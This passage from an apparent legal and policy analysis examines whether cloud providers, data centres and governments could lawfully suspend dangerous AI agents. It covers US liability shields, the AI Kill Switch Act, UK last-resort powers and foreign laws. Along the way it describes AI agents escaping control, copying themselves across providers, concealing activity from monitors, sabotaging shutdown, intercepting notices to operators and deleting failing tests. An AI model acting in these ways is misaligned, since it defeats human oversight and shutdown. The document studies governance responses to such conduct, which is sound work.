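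Congress might also abolish the protection. The *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), a Senate bill from Lindsey Graham, Dick Durbin and eight colleagues of both parties, would repeal all of Section 230. Repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online*. The Epoch Times' *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier* reported that a House bill from Harriet Hageman would end it sooner, at the end of December 2026. Both bills went to committee. When Medill News Service covered the Senate bill's prospects, Richard Blumenthal, one of the bill's sponsors, responded by promoting a different bill.

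A narrower change has better prospects. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported in November that a bill from Durbin and Josh Hawley was part of a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence legislation. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Those lawsuits concern content that platforms carry, so the bill poses little threat to firms that block things. Full repeal would also remove (c)(2), although the sponsors of repeal are mainly concerned with people harmed by content that platforms left up. Bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, but a shield for AI emergencies would still be more secure in its own statute.

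### Would it protect a firm that suspends an AI agent?

Most cloud providers would qualify as providers of an interactive computer service. If Kaspersky's update servers were enough for it to qualify, a business that rents servers to thousands of customers should qualify too. The definition explicitly includes internet access providers. A colocation operator is a harder case, because it may not run any of the servers itself. An electricity utility almost certainly would not qualify.

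The harder question is whether an agent is "material". *Zango* and *Enigma* both concerned software, so an agent's program files could count. The argument is strongest if the agent is sending malware or fraudulent emails, since the provider is then restricting the availability of things the Ninth Circuit has already said might be objectionable. But a provider that suspends an agent usually objects to the agent's conduct, not its files, which may be identical to those of a harmless agent in another account.

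A training run fits the wording even less well. Until training finishes, there may be nothing for anyone to access except the customer's own data and partly trained weights. A provider could argue that it is restricting the availability of those weights, but a court could reply that Congress was writing about content people might encounter online. Two years after Section 230, Congress protected online services that disable access to "material or activity" in good faith because of alleged copyright infringement. That broader phrase suggests Congress knew how to cover conduct when it wanted to.

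Contract claims are the third uncertainty. In *Zango*, the Ninth Circuit quoted its own earlier remark that (c)(2) protects providers from claims over removing a customer's post, "such as breach of contract or unfair business practices". The remark helps providers, but it came from a footnote in a case where (c)(2) was not at issue, so it does not bind later courts. It also concerned only a post, and a court might hesitate to extend it to claims by a developer that paid hundreds of millions of dollars for computing power under a negotiated promise of uninterrupted service.

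The word "voluntarily" creates a further problem if officials are involved. A provider that acts on an official's informal request can probably still say it acted voluntarily, but one that obeys a binding order probably cannot. It would need the law that authorised the order to protect it from lawsuits.

Section 230(c)(2) might therefore protect a cloud provider that suspends an agent for spreading malware. Its protection for suspending a training run, or an agent that is quietly copying itself, is too doubtful to change a cautious legal department's advice.

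### Two other shields

Two other American statutes protect private firms that respond to danger, and each solves a problem that Section 230 leaves open. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to watch for attacks and warn one another. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to report suspected crimes and protects them for doing so.

| | Section 230(c)(2)(A) | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Bank Secrecy Act |
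|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Providers and users of interactive computer services | Private companies and other private entities | Banks, other financial institutions and their staff |
| What it protects | Restricting access to objectionable material | Monitoring systems; sharing and receiving threat information | Reporting a possible violation of law to the government |
| State of mind | Good faith | A cybersecurity purpose, and compliance with the Act's rules | No express test; appeals courts have disagreed over whether to require good faith |
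| Contract claims | Not mentioned | Within a general ban on lawsuits over the protected acts | Expressly barred, including under arbitration agreements |
| Cutting somebody off | Protected if it restricts "material" | Firms may use some defensive measures, but the lawsuit ban does not cover them | Freezing or closing an account is not covered |
| Duty to act | None | None, even after receiving a warning | Banks must report specified suspicious transactions |
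| Expiry | None | Fixed date, which Congress has extended | None |

The cybersecurity law gives companies permission to act as well as protection from lawsuits. It allows them to monitor their own systems, and other people's with written consent, despite other laws that might forbid it. They may also use defensive measures on those systems, such as blocking hostile traffic, provided the measures don't destroy or substantially harm somebody else's system without consent. A utility would need both permission and protection to disconnect an AI system. Protection from lawsuits would not release it from its duty to serve a customer, so lawmakers would first have to give it the right to disconnect.

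The cybersecurity law's protection, as written, is also stronger than Section 230's. Courts must "promptly" dismiss lawsuits over monitoring and information sharing that comply with the Act. That wording would make it harder for a court to treat the protection as only a defence to liability, as the Ninth Circuit did with Section 230. But the ban on lawsuits doesn't cover defensive measures, so a company that is protected when it monitors an attack and shares information about it could still be sued for stopping it.

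Congress set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025 and did not renew it in time. The law lapsed during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November 2025 with a short extension. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, so a firm that wants to rely on the Act has to check whether Congress has renewed it again. Temporary laws force legislators to review whether a protection still makes sense, but emergency powers could accidentally lapse just when they are most needed.

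The Bank Secrecy Act protects banks from lawsuits only for reporting. A bank that closes a customer's account after filing a report has to rely on its contract, just as a cloud provider does. But unlike Section 230, the Act expressly bars contract claims, and it also requires banks to report. An AI law could likewise require providers to report signs of loss of control and protect them when they do, while letting them decide whether to suspend.

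### What an AI clause would have to settle

Nobody appears to have published a safe harbor for infrastructure firms that suspend an AI system on their own judgment. The phrase is common in AI policy, but it usually refers to something else. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one in 2024 for researchers who test AI systems for flaws, and a 2025 bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would have protected AI developers from some claims when professionals use their products. A clause for suspensions might read:

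> An infrastructure firm is not liable to its customer or anyone else for temporarily suspending an AI system if the firm honestly believes the system is causing or about to cause serious harm, or has escaped its operator's control. The firm must record facts that support this belief, suspend no more than it needs to, and notify the customer and a designated authority within 24 hours. The protection lasts 72 hours unless a court extends it. It does not cover gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a suspension intended to disadvantage a competitor.

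The trigger depends on what a system is doing, which avoids the dispute over the meaning of "material". It covers an agent that attacks hospitals and a training run that produces a model capable of escaping, as long as the danger is imminent. "Serious harm" still needs a definition, because without one a provider could claim protection for suspending an agent that sends annoying emails.

Lawmakers then have to choose whether to require an honest belief or a reasonable one. A reasonable-belief test would let more customers recover their losses, but a court would need to compare the provider's decision with what a competent operator would have done. That would probably require expert witnesses and a long case, so the provider would lose the quick dismissal that made the protection attractive. As a compromise, the draft requires the belief to be honest and the provider to be able to show a judge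 the facts behind it. A customer could still argue that those facts were inadequate, but the judge would have a record made at the time of the suspension to read at the start of the case.

Because the protection excludes gross negligence, providers can still be sued for the worst mistakes. Gross negligence generally means an extreme failure of care, such as suspending the wrong hospital because nobody checked the account number. But almost any suspended customer could allege it, and the protection would do little for providers if the allegation alone allowed a case to continue. The law could require the customer to set out specific facts at the start, as Enigma did about its rival's motives.

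The choice of claims to block is more political. Contract claims are the easiest to justify blocking, because customers can negotiate a lower price to reflect the risk of suspension or buy a backup service. Outsiders, such as patients, can't do either. Blocking a patient's injury claim would leave her to bear the harm from a decision made by a company she has never heard of, but allowing it would leave the provider with the liability it probably fears most. Lawmakers could block claims for lost profits and leave physical injury to the ordinary rules. Providers would then be most hesitant to suspend systems on which lives depend, though that hesitation may be appropriate.

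A suspended customer should also keep the right to ask a court to restore service. Such an order limits the harm from a mistaken suspension without exposing the provider to large damages. Congress should enact this protection, because a state law cannot block claims under federal statutes such as the antitrust laws.

Notifying the customer is harder than it seems because a capable agent may have access to its operator's email, and the provider's message could warn the agent before a human reads it. Providers would need another channel, such as a phone number the customer registered in advance. A 24-hour deadline for notice also gives the provider time to act before it has to explain itself.

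The record should include evidence from the agent's machines as well as the provider's reasons. If the provider deletes the machines, it may destroy the evidence needed to decide whether the suspension was right. It could instead pause them and keep a copy of their memory and storage that only investigators can access. Perez found that none of the AI governance instruments he surveyed fully specifies what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume. A safe harbor could fill part of that gap by protecting only providers that preserve this evidence.

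The right time limit depends on how long an investigation takes. The copyright law offers one precedent. When a user disputes a takedown, the online service must generally restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the person who complained goes to court. Many suspended businesses could not wait that long. Seventy-two hours is arbitrary, but a short limit moves the decision to a court while the customer's business can still be saved. The provider can keep a dangerous agent offline after the deadline, but it does so at its own legal risk unless a court approves.

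### Rivals, false alarms and inaction

The most troubling objection is that cloud companies could use suspensions to hurt competitors. They host AI developers whose models compete with their own, and a suspension during a product launch could do lasting damage even if it ended after three days. The obvious answer is to exclude anticompetitive suspensions from protection, which is the approach the Ninth Circuit took in *Enigma*. But such an exclusion can lead to years of litigation. Enigma sued in early 2017, and more than six years later the courts were still deciding whether its complaint could go forward.

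The exclusion therefore creates a dilemma. If a suspicion of rivalry is enough to defeat the protection, the providers with the most important AI customers will rarely be able to count on it. But if courts demand proof of a bad motive before a case can begin, a dishonest provider will usually escape liability, because the evidence is in its own files. One solution is to let a provider suspend a direct competitor immediately but require it to give its evidence to an independent reviewer within a day. The provider would keep its protection only if the reviewer agreed that the evidence was genuine. A competent reviewer would have to be available at short notice, but this would still be faster than litigating the provider's motive.

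Another objection is that providers will suspend too often once they can't be sued for good-faith mistakes. Small customers would be most at risk, because a provider loses little revenue by cutting them off. Banking offers some evidence of such overcaution. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, and critics have long complained that many are defensive filings with little value to investigators. The comparison is imperfect, since banks also face penalties for failing to report, and a report harms the customer far less than a suspension does. The banking example suggests that protection combined with a penalty for inaction produces many false alarms. Protection alone should produce fewer, and the requirement to suspend no more than necessary would reduce the harm from each one.

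The opposite objection is that a safe harbor will not make firms act when they have no reason of their own to act. It makes suspension cheaper without changing what the provider loses by waiting. In the earlier example, the provider expected to lose $5 million if the agent was dangerous and stayed online. Suppose instead that all the victims are strangers and the provider would lose only $100,000. Suspending now saves the provider an expected $20,000, but its expected legal fees under the safe harbor are still $200,000, so it leaves the agent running however much harm the strangers suffer.

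Lawmakers could reduce those legal fees further, for instance by making customers who bring hopeless cases pay the provider's costs. They could also remove the old *Prodigy* problem by providing that looking for dangerous agents does not by itself make a firm liable for missing one. That would encourage more monitoring. But neither change would give an indifferent provider a strong reason to act, and the second might even protect a firm that saw and ignored clear warnings, unless the law excluded that case.

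Some evidence also suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main obstacle to stopping AI systems. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that no stop occurred in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, agentic cases mostly lacked the technical capacity for one, while legal or institutional gaps mattered more for informational, economic and societal harms. These proportions are rough because they depend on the models' judgment about what could have happened. But a safe harbor cannot help a provider that is unable to isolate one agent from the rest of a customer's business.

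A safe harbor is still worth having for when a provider can stop an agent and has reason to, but hesitates because the suspension could lead to a costly lawsuit. This is probably rare among cloud providers whose standard contracts already cap damages. It is more likely at a colocation operator with weaker contracts and less money for lawyers, or at any provider whose customer runs services for hospitals, banks or other businesses that might sue. These firms would benefit most from a clause written for AI, and some of them get the least protection from Section 230.

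## The case for a duty to act on government orders

A safe harbor reduces the legal risk of suspending a dangerous agent, but it gives an indifferent provider no reason to act. An enforceable order would. If the provider has to pay $2 million for every day it disobeys, obeying is cheaper even when it thinks the agent is probably harmless. It would obey a mistaken order for the same reason, so it matters a great deal who may give orders and what evidence they need.

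Supporters of a legal duty worry that companies merely permitted to stop a dangerous AI system may not do it, so they want the law to make someone responsible. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The analogy is loose, because a cloud company has a department for handling abuse and the riders were strangers to one another.

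Government can also coordinate firms that have no authority over one another. Suppose an agent runs copies of itself on three cloud providers. One provider suspends its copy on Monday, and by Tuesday the other two copies have rented machines from a fourth company. The agent is still running, even though every firm may have acted sensibly on what it knew. A provider's contracts give it power only over its own customers, and a safe harbor does not extend that power. An official could order all four companies to act at the same time and could pass on intelligence that competitors would not share with each other. Under a common order, no firm would risk losing the customer to a rival by acting first, since its rivals would have the same order.

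The argument is even stronger for electricity utilities, which have a duty to serve. Protection from lawsuits would leave that duty in place, but a statute could make a shutdown order a lawful ground for disconnection.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The main American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in July as H.R. 9917. The Secretary of Homeland Security would be in charge, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

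The bill binds only companies that meet two financial tests. Developing the AI system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. The company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. The company must also operate the technology, or a system that incorporates it, and offer the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

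The computing test could exclude a system that has not become any safer. If cloud prices halved, a system that took $150 million of computing to develop would count as a $75 million system and no longer be covered. The secretary would have to update both definitions every year, taking account of what the systems can do, so an attentive secretary could correct this.

Within 90 days of enactment, the secretary would have to write a rule imposing a capability duty, which would require covered companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The secretary would also have to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a system, removing one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. A hospital that relies on the model might then keep using the earlier version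 while engineers investigate the newer one.

The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
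- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the category for deaths and economic damage requires any harm, so an official could intervene as soon as a model hid its activity from a monitor. The loss-of-control category also covers more than the bill's serious examples, such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Companies would have to report every covered incident within 15 days, and CISA could receive thousands of reports of such behaviour.

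The secretary could order nothing without an incident, though. The definitions exclude red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and "other structured testing". If evaluators found in testing that a model would copy itself across the internet given the chance, the secretary could not use this power to keep it offline.

The July break-in at Hugging Face is a fair test of the bill's wording, because the text dates from 13 July and OpenAI didn't disclose the incident until 21 July. According to Perez, the agents were taking an internal test of their hacking abilities when they escaped to the open internet. OpenAI could have argued that the testing exclusion applied. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing",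 so the outcome is hard to predict. An order would probably have come too late anyway. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and the secretary would not have known which company to order until OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The House bill sets out a more careful procedure. The secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, and the action must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and the records of its behaviour, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance, and Congress receives a report. The duty to preserve evidence fills one of the gaps Perez found in existing instruments, but the bill has no rule on when the system may start again.

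A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to petition the secretary, who has five days to decide. If the secretary does not respond in that time, the petition is denied. The order stays in force throughout, so a company could be offline for a week before this first appeal ends. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill gives neither right to customers who lose the service.

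Civil penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. For a company that barely meets the revenue test, $20 million is more than fourteen days' revenue from the technology. A company earning $20 billion a year from its models takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the maximum fine and still have revenue left over. The government would need to use the bill's other remedy, a civil action by the Attorney General, to make that company obey.

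The bill gives a company that receives an order no liability shield for obeying it, no compensation if the order was a mistake, and no date on which the order expires. The Act itself has no expiry date either. A company sued by its customers could argue that the order left it no choice, which is often a good defence to a contract claim, but it would have to raise that defence in each lawsuit.

Congress had not passed a law for stopping AI systems when Perez published his survey in October 2026. Lieu's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

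The executive branch has not filled the gap. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, recognises the risks of agents but, as Perez notes, does not say who may order one stopped. It expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage and requires a human defendant. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on checkpoints for new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Those measures would affect how fast companies build new systems but would not give anyone the authority to stop one already running.

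### Would the bill reach a cloud company?

A cloud company that resells another developer's model probably falls within the House bill. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, a service that runs the models on Amazon's machines. Amazon therefore operates a system that incorporates the model and makes it available through a hosted service, so only the revenue test remains. The $500 million must come from "such technology", so the rest of Amazon's cloud revenue should not count. The bill does not settle whether a reseller that earns $300 million from each of two developers' models can count the amounts separately and stay below the threshold.

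The answer changes when the same company rents out plain machines and the customer loads its own model. The government could argue that the cloud company operates "a system that incorporates" the model, because the model sits on its servers. It would still have to show that the company makes the model available to third parties, and a court would probably say that the company supplies computing power and the customer supplies the model. The argument is weaker against a colocation operator or a network carrier, and close to hopeless against a utility.

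In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations. The firm does not offer the model to anyone else and is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The original developer may well be a covered company, but ordering it to act would achieve nothing because it has no control over that copy. The data centre's landlord could cut the power, but nothing in the bill lets the secretary order it to, so the bill would leave the decision to infrastructure firms in the situation where they matter most.

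A future secretary might use the annual update to add infrastructure firms to the definition of a covered entity. Those firms would argue that the power to update a definition does not allow the secretary to regulate a different industry. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming infrastructure firms in the statute.

### Britain's last-resort powers

In November 2025 the UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, then proposed new clause 12 (NC12), titled *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives and one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

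NC12 would have allowed ministers to make regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems used or deployed by one. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a compromise of important computer networks, and that the compromise posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defined catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

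Its capability duty was more practical than the American one. Data-centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out an order, keep a secure channel open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have had seven days to explain the order to Parliament.

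The Commons passed the bill without the clause. By late August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had put forward a revised version of it in the House of Lords. The new clause, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), covers AI systems deployed on a substantial scale and places duties on the companies that deploy them as well as on data-centre operators. Anyone who failed in those duties could go to prison for up to two years.

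The drafting needs work because the clause does not expressly make it an offence to ignore a shutdown order. The offence it creates covers failure to meet requirements set by regulations, such as installing the equipment. Ministers could take powers to turn systems off directly if they reasonably believed that somebody was committing an offence or about to commit one. The operator was then supposed to receive written notice of the intervention and of its right to go to the High Court, which could order compensation. In the Lords version, the notice requirement cites the subsection on prison sentences, apparently because nobody updated the numbering when that subsection was added.

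Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net" that would halt a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026). But under his amendment, the power could be used only after a compromise had happened. Another of his amendments would let the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards for frontier systems that pose a material risk to essential services. If a system failed to meet them, the institute could require its provider to suspend it without waiting for an incident. However, that power would apply only to the system's provider or operator, and a data-centre landlord is probably neither.

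The bill covers data centres above certain electricity thresholds, but a dangerous agent may need only a small site. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed letting the communications regulator extend the bill to a smaller data centre if an incident there would significantly affect the economy or daily life. That would help with a small site that serves hospitals, but an obscure one rented by a rogue agent might still not be covered.

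The government rejected the last-resort power in September. Nina Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* that the Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told the BBC that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly objected that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

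This is a good argument against the claim that a British switch would make Britain safe, but a weaker one against the amendment, which would allow machines to be shut down as well as access to be blocked. If an agent is attacking hospitals from a data centre outside London, the British government is best placed to stop it, and the existence of other models abroad is no reason to leave that one running. The power is nearly useless against an agent running in Virginia, so its value depends on where agents that threaten Britain are likely to run.

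At least one company that could receive such orders supported them. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that emergency powers over data centres were "a necessary safeguard", but only half a solution while Britain depended on foreign technology companies. He also wanted the government to buy from British companies, which would help Civo.

### The powers ministers asked for instead

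The government rejected a kill switch but sought other broad powers in the same bill. Clause 43 lets the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to take or stop an action to reduce a risk to national security connected with important computer networks. In August the government proposed extending the clause to other companies that provide essential goods or services. On its face, the wording is broad enough for a minister to tell a data-centre operator to disconnect a tenant's AI agent.

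The government also proposed "vendor-related directions", which are set out in UK Parliament's amendment list. A minister could order a company to stop using a supplier's goods or services, or to remove, disable or modify them, if their use creates or could create a risk to national security. The direction must be necessary and proportionate. Martin (2026) explained in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the government had adapted powers it once used against Huawei equipment in mobile networks. The new powers cover data centres, energy, water, transport and health.

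These directions suit some AI emergencies better than others. A minister could use one to order a water company to disable an AI system it had bought. The wording is a poor fit for ordering a data centre to cut off a dangerous customer, because the risk has to come from goods or services that the data centre uses, and the customer is buying services from it. Clause 43 would fit that case better.

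Both powers allow earlier action than the American bill. Liz Lloyd, the cybersecurity minister, said the vendor powers "mean we can act before a threat materialises", and the phrase "could arise" in the legislation supports that claim. The drawback is secrecy. Martin reported that ministers would have to name the company that received a direction but not the supplier it concerned, and that they could forbid the company to discuss it. Neither power comes with the emergency exercises and standing equipment that Sobel and Clement-Jones wanted, so a minister could have full legal authority to issue an order and then learn that the operator has no quick way to isolate one customer.

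In October the government added a further AI clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause would help the government understand AI-related security incidents and prevent repeats. Regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. Elle Smith objected in an UnHerd opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), that the clause would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, and that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. She also cited research finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. For a country that depends on foreign models, one risk of more demanding rules is that developers could be slower to offer them there.

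The bill was nearly through Parliament in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### California, South Korea, Vietnam and the European Union

In 2024, California came close to requiring infrastructure firms to prepare for shutdowns. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which is best known for its duties on AI developers but also covered operators of very large computing clusters. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a leading model, the operator would have had to verify the customer's identity and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

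Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. His objection has some force against the cluster duty, which covered only clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold took tens of thousands of the best chips then on sale, and a rogue agent can run on far fewer. The AI transparency law that Newsom signed a year later contains no shutdown duty.

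The other three laws are in force. They all give public authorities some means of stopping an AI system, but with different targets.

| Law | Who must act | When | Does it reach infrastructure firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers and operators of very large computing clusters | At all times, since firms had to keep the capability ready | Yes, explicitly |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, article 60 | Those who develop or use intelligent information technology or provide services based on it | When necessary to prevent urgent harm to human life or health | Arguably, since the Act counts cloud computing as such a technology |
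| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, article 12 | Developers and providers, with help from deployers and users | After a serious incident | Not explicitly |
| European Union, AI Act, article 93 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | After a breach of the Act's duties or a serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk | Only if the firm also provides a model |

South Korea's article 60 comes closest to a power to order an emergency shutdown. The head of a central government agency may request one, and the recipient must comply unless it has a justifiable reason not to. The article does not settle whether, for example, a cloud provider could refuse because it could not isolate the system without disconnecting a hospital.

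Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident. The authorities can then demand a suspension if necessary. The companies closest to the model therefore have a duty to act before the authorities intervene, but this duty does not help when a system has escaped their control.

The EU's power is slower. The European Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That could cost a large company much more than Lieu's daily penalties. But the procedure resembles a product recall and would suit a model with a dangerous flaw better than an agent that is already copying itself.

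### Extending orders to the infrastructure

Perez found that even the seven instruments with binding stopping requirements do not fully specify how to coordinate a stop. American state laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose risks. Perez proposes an emergency power over infrastructure, a capability duty, and an enforceable right for supervisors and independent evaluators to obtain the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, because he expects failures to be normal in systems this complex.

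In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues argued that cloud companies could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, because advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power and a small number of firms supply most of it. Providers could secure the systems they host, keep records of large customers, check what those customers are doing and enforce the rules against violators. A government would then deal with a few large providers instead of searching for every developer. The approach is best suited to huge training runs, which are hard to hide, and is less reliable for an agent spread across several small accounts.

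An infrastructure order would need a different definition from Lieu's. A revenue test makes sense for developers, because those with the most revenue usually have the most users, but not for colocation centres, where a small operator may house the one cabinet that matters. The law could cover any firm that supplies computing, hosting, network links or power to the system named in the order, and reserve the costly capability duty for larger firms. A small operator would still have to disconnect a cabinet when told to, but would not have to staff an emergency desk all night.

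The law would also have to release utilities and other regulated suppliers from any duty to keep serving the customer, and protect every recipient of an order from lawsuits for obeying it. Protection from these lawsuits is easier to justify than a safe harbor for voluntary suspensions, because the firm did not make the decision. The order could cover several firms at once and expire after a few days unless a court extended it. Congress could build on Lieu's bill, which already includes a proportionality rule and a duty to preserve evidence.

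### Late orders and uninformed officials

The most practical objection is that an order would arrive too late. Before CISA could issue one under the House bill, somebody would have to notice the incident, report it and persuade officials that it qualified, and the secretary would have to consult two other senior officials. The 15-day reporting deadline alone could make the order too late. An agent that doubled its number of copies every six hours would go from one copy to 16 in a day and 4,096 in three days, and it would run out of machines to rent long before the report was due.

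Better drafting could remove much of this delay. Business Quarter explained that the British bill requires a first report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. The bill also covers some significant incidents that have not yet disrupted a service. A law could also let one official give a temporary order by telephone and complete the consultation afterwards. Regular exercises would show in advance whether anyone answers a data centre's emergency number. Governments can move fast when they already have the legal power, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

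Officials would still be slower than an engineer who is already looking at the traffic. Supporters of orders reply that officials don't need to be as fast, because a firm could suspend the agent under its contract while the government deliberated. But once an official process exists, a company's lawyers may advise it to report the problem and wait, since nobody can blame it for disobeying an order it hasn't received. The power to issue orders could therefore make the first hours of an emergency worse unless it came with a duty to report within hours, which would limit the delay, and a safe harbor, which would make it less risky for firms to act in the meantime.

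The other serious objection is that officials know less than the firms they would command. CISA would start without a cloud provider's records or a developer's experience of how its model usually behaves. If it relied on the developer's account, a developer that wanted to keep its product online could describe an escape as a minor fault. The bill lets the secretary subpoena documents and testimony, but subpoenas are suited to investigations that last weeks.

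Yet the firms' knowledge is also incomplete, because each cloud provider sees only the copies on its own machines. An agency that receives reports from all of them could recognise that one agent was behind several seemingly unrelated intrusions, and it may also have secret intelligence. Perez's proposed right of access to evidence would help officials gather such information before an emergency, as would inspectors at the AI Security Institute or the evaluators that Amodei wants inside the laboratories.

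An order can also leave technical choices to the people who understand the equipment. An official who orders a provider to "stop every workload under this account by six o'clock and preserve the machines" needs to know which account is dangerous, but the provider can work out how to isolate it. If officials cannot identify the account, they must either wait or shut down more than necessary. The British last-resort clause would let a minister close an entire data centre, so an ill-informed minister could stop the agent but also shut down every other tenant's services.

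## What existing emergency powers over infrastructure would allow

Governments have long held emergency powers over electricity, communications and industry. If one of these already let officials stop a dangerous AI system, new laws like Lieu's bill would be less urgent. American officials could try to use several old statutes, but Congress wrote each for a different emergency, and none clearly lets them order a data centre to shut down. Australian law comes closer to allowing such an order.

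### Emergency orders to the power grid

The Federal Power Act contains two emergency powers. One, section 202(c), dates from 1935 and applies in wartime, or when a surge in demand, a shortage of electricity or "other causes" create an emergency. It lets the Secretary of Energy order, without notice or a hearing, temporary connections and whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity will best meet the emergency.

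The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes this as broad discretion to order almost any temporary change to the electricity system. But the actions listed in the U.S. Code all involve supplying electricity or connecting equipment. The government could argue that the power to decide which deliveries best meet an emergency includes the power to deny electricity to a single building. Past practice offers little support for that argument. Since 2000 the Department of Energy has used the section in 39 events, mainly to keep power plants available, and the Congressional Research Service found no order requiring even a generator to produce less.

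The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also narrowed the power in September 2026, when it threw out an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open. A government lawyer had told the court in May that Congress had left it to the secretary alone to decide "how much risk is too much risk", S&P Global reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court limited the section to threats to the grid's reliability that the department itself has to deal with at once. An agent that extorts money from hospitals does not pose that kind of threat.

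An agent that attacks the grid itself might fall under section 215A, which Congress added in 2015. The President must first identify a "grid security emergency" in writing, such as a malicious electronic act that is disrupting, or is about to disrupt, equipment essential to the high-voltage grid. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary can then give orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure. A large data centre connected to the high-voltage grid is arguably a user, so the secretary might be able to order it to shut down. The data centre's lawyers could answer that software cannot act maliciously without a human wrongdoer behind it, and the definition does not settle that question. The order must also protect the grid, so this power would not cover an attack that harms only hospitals.

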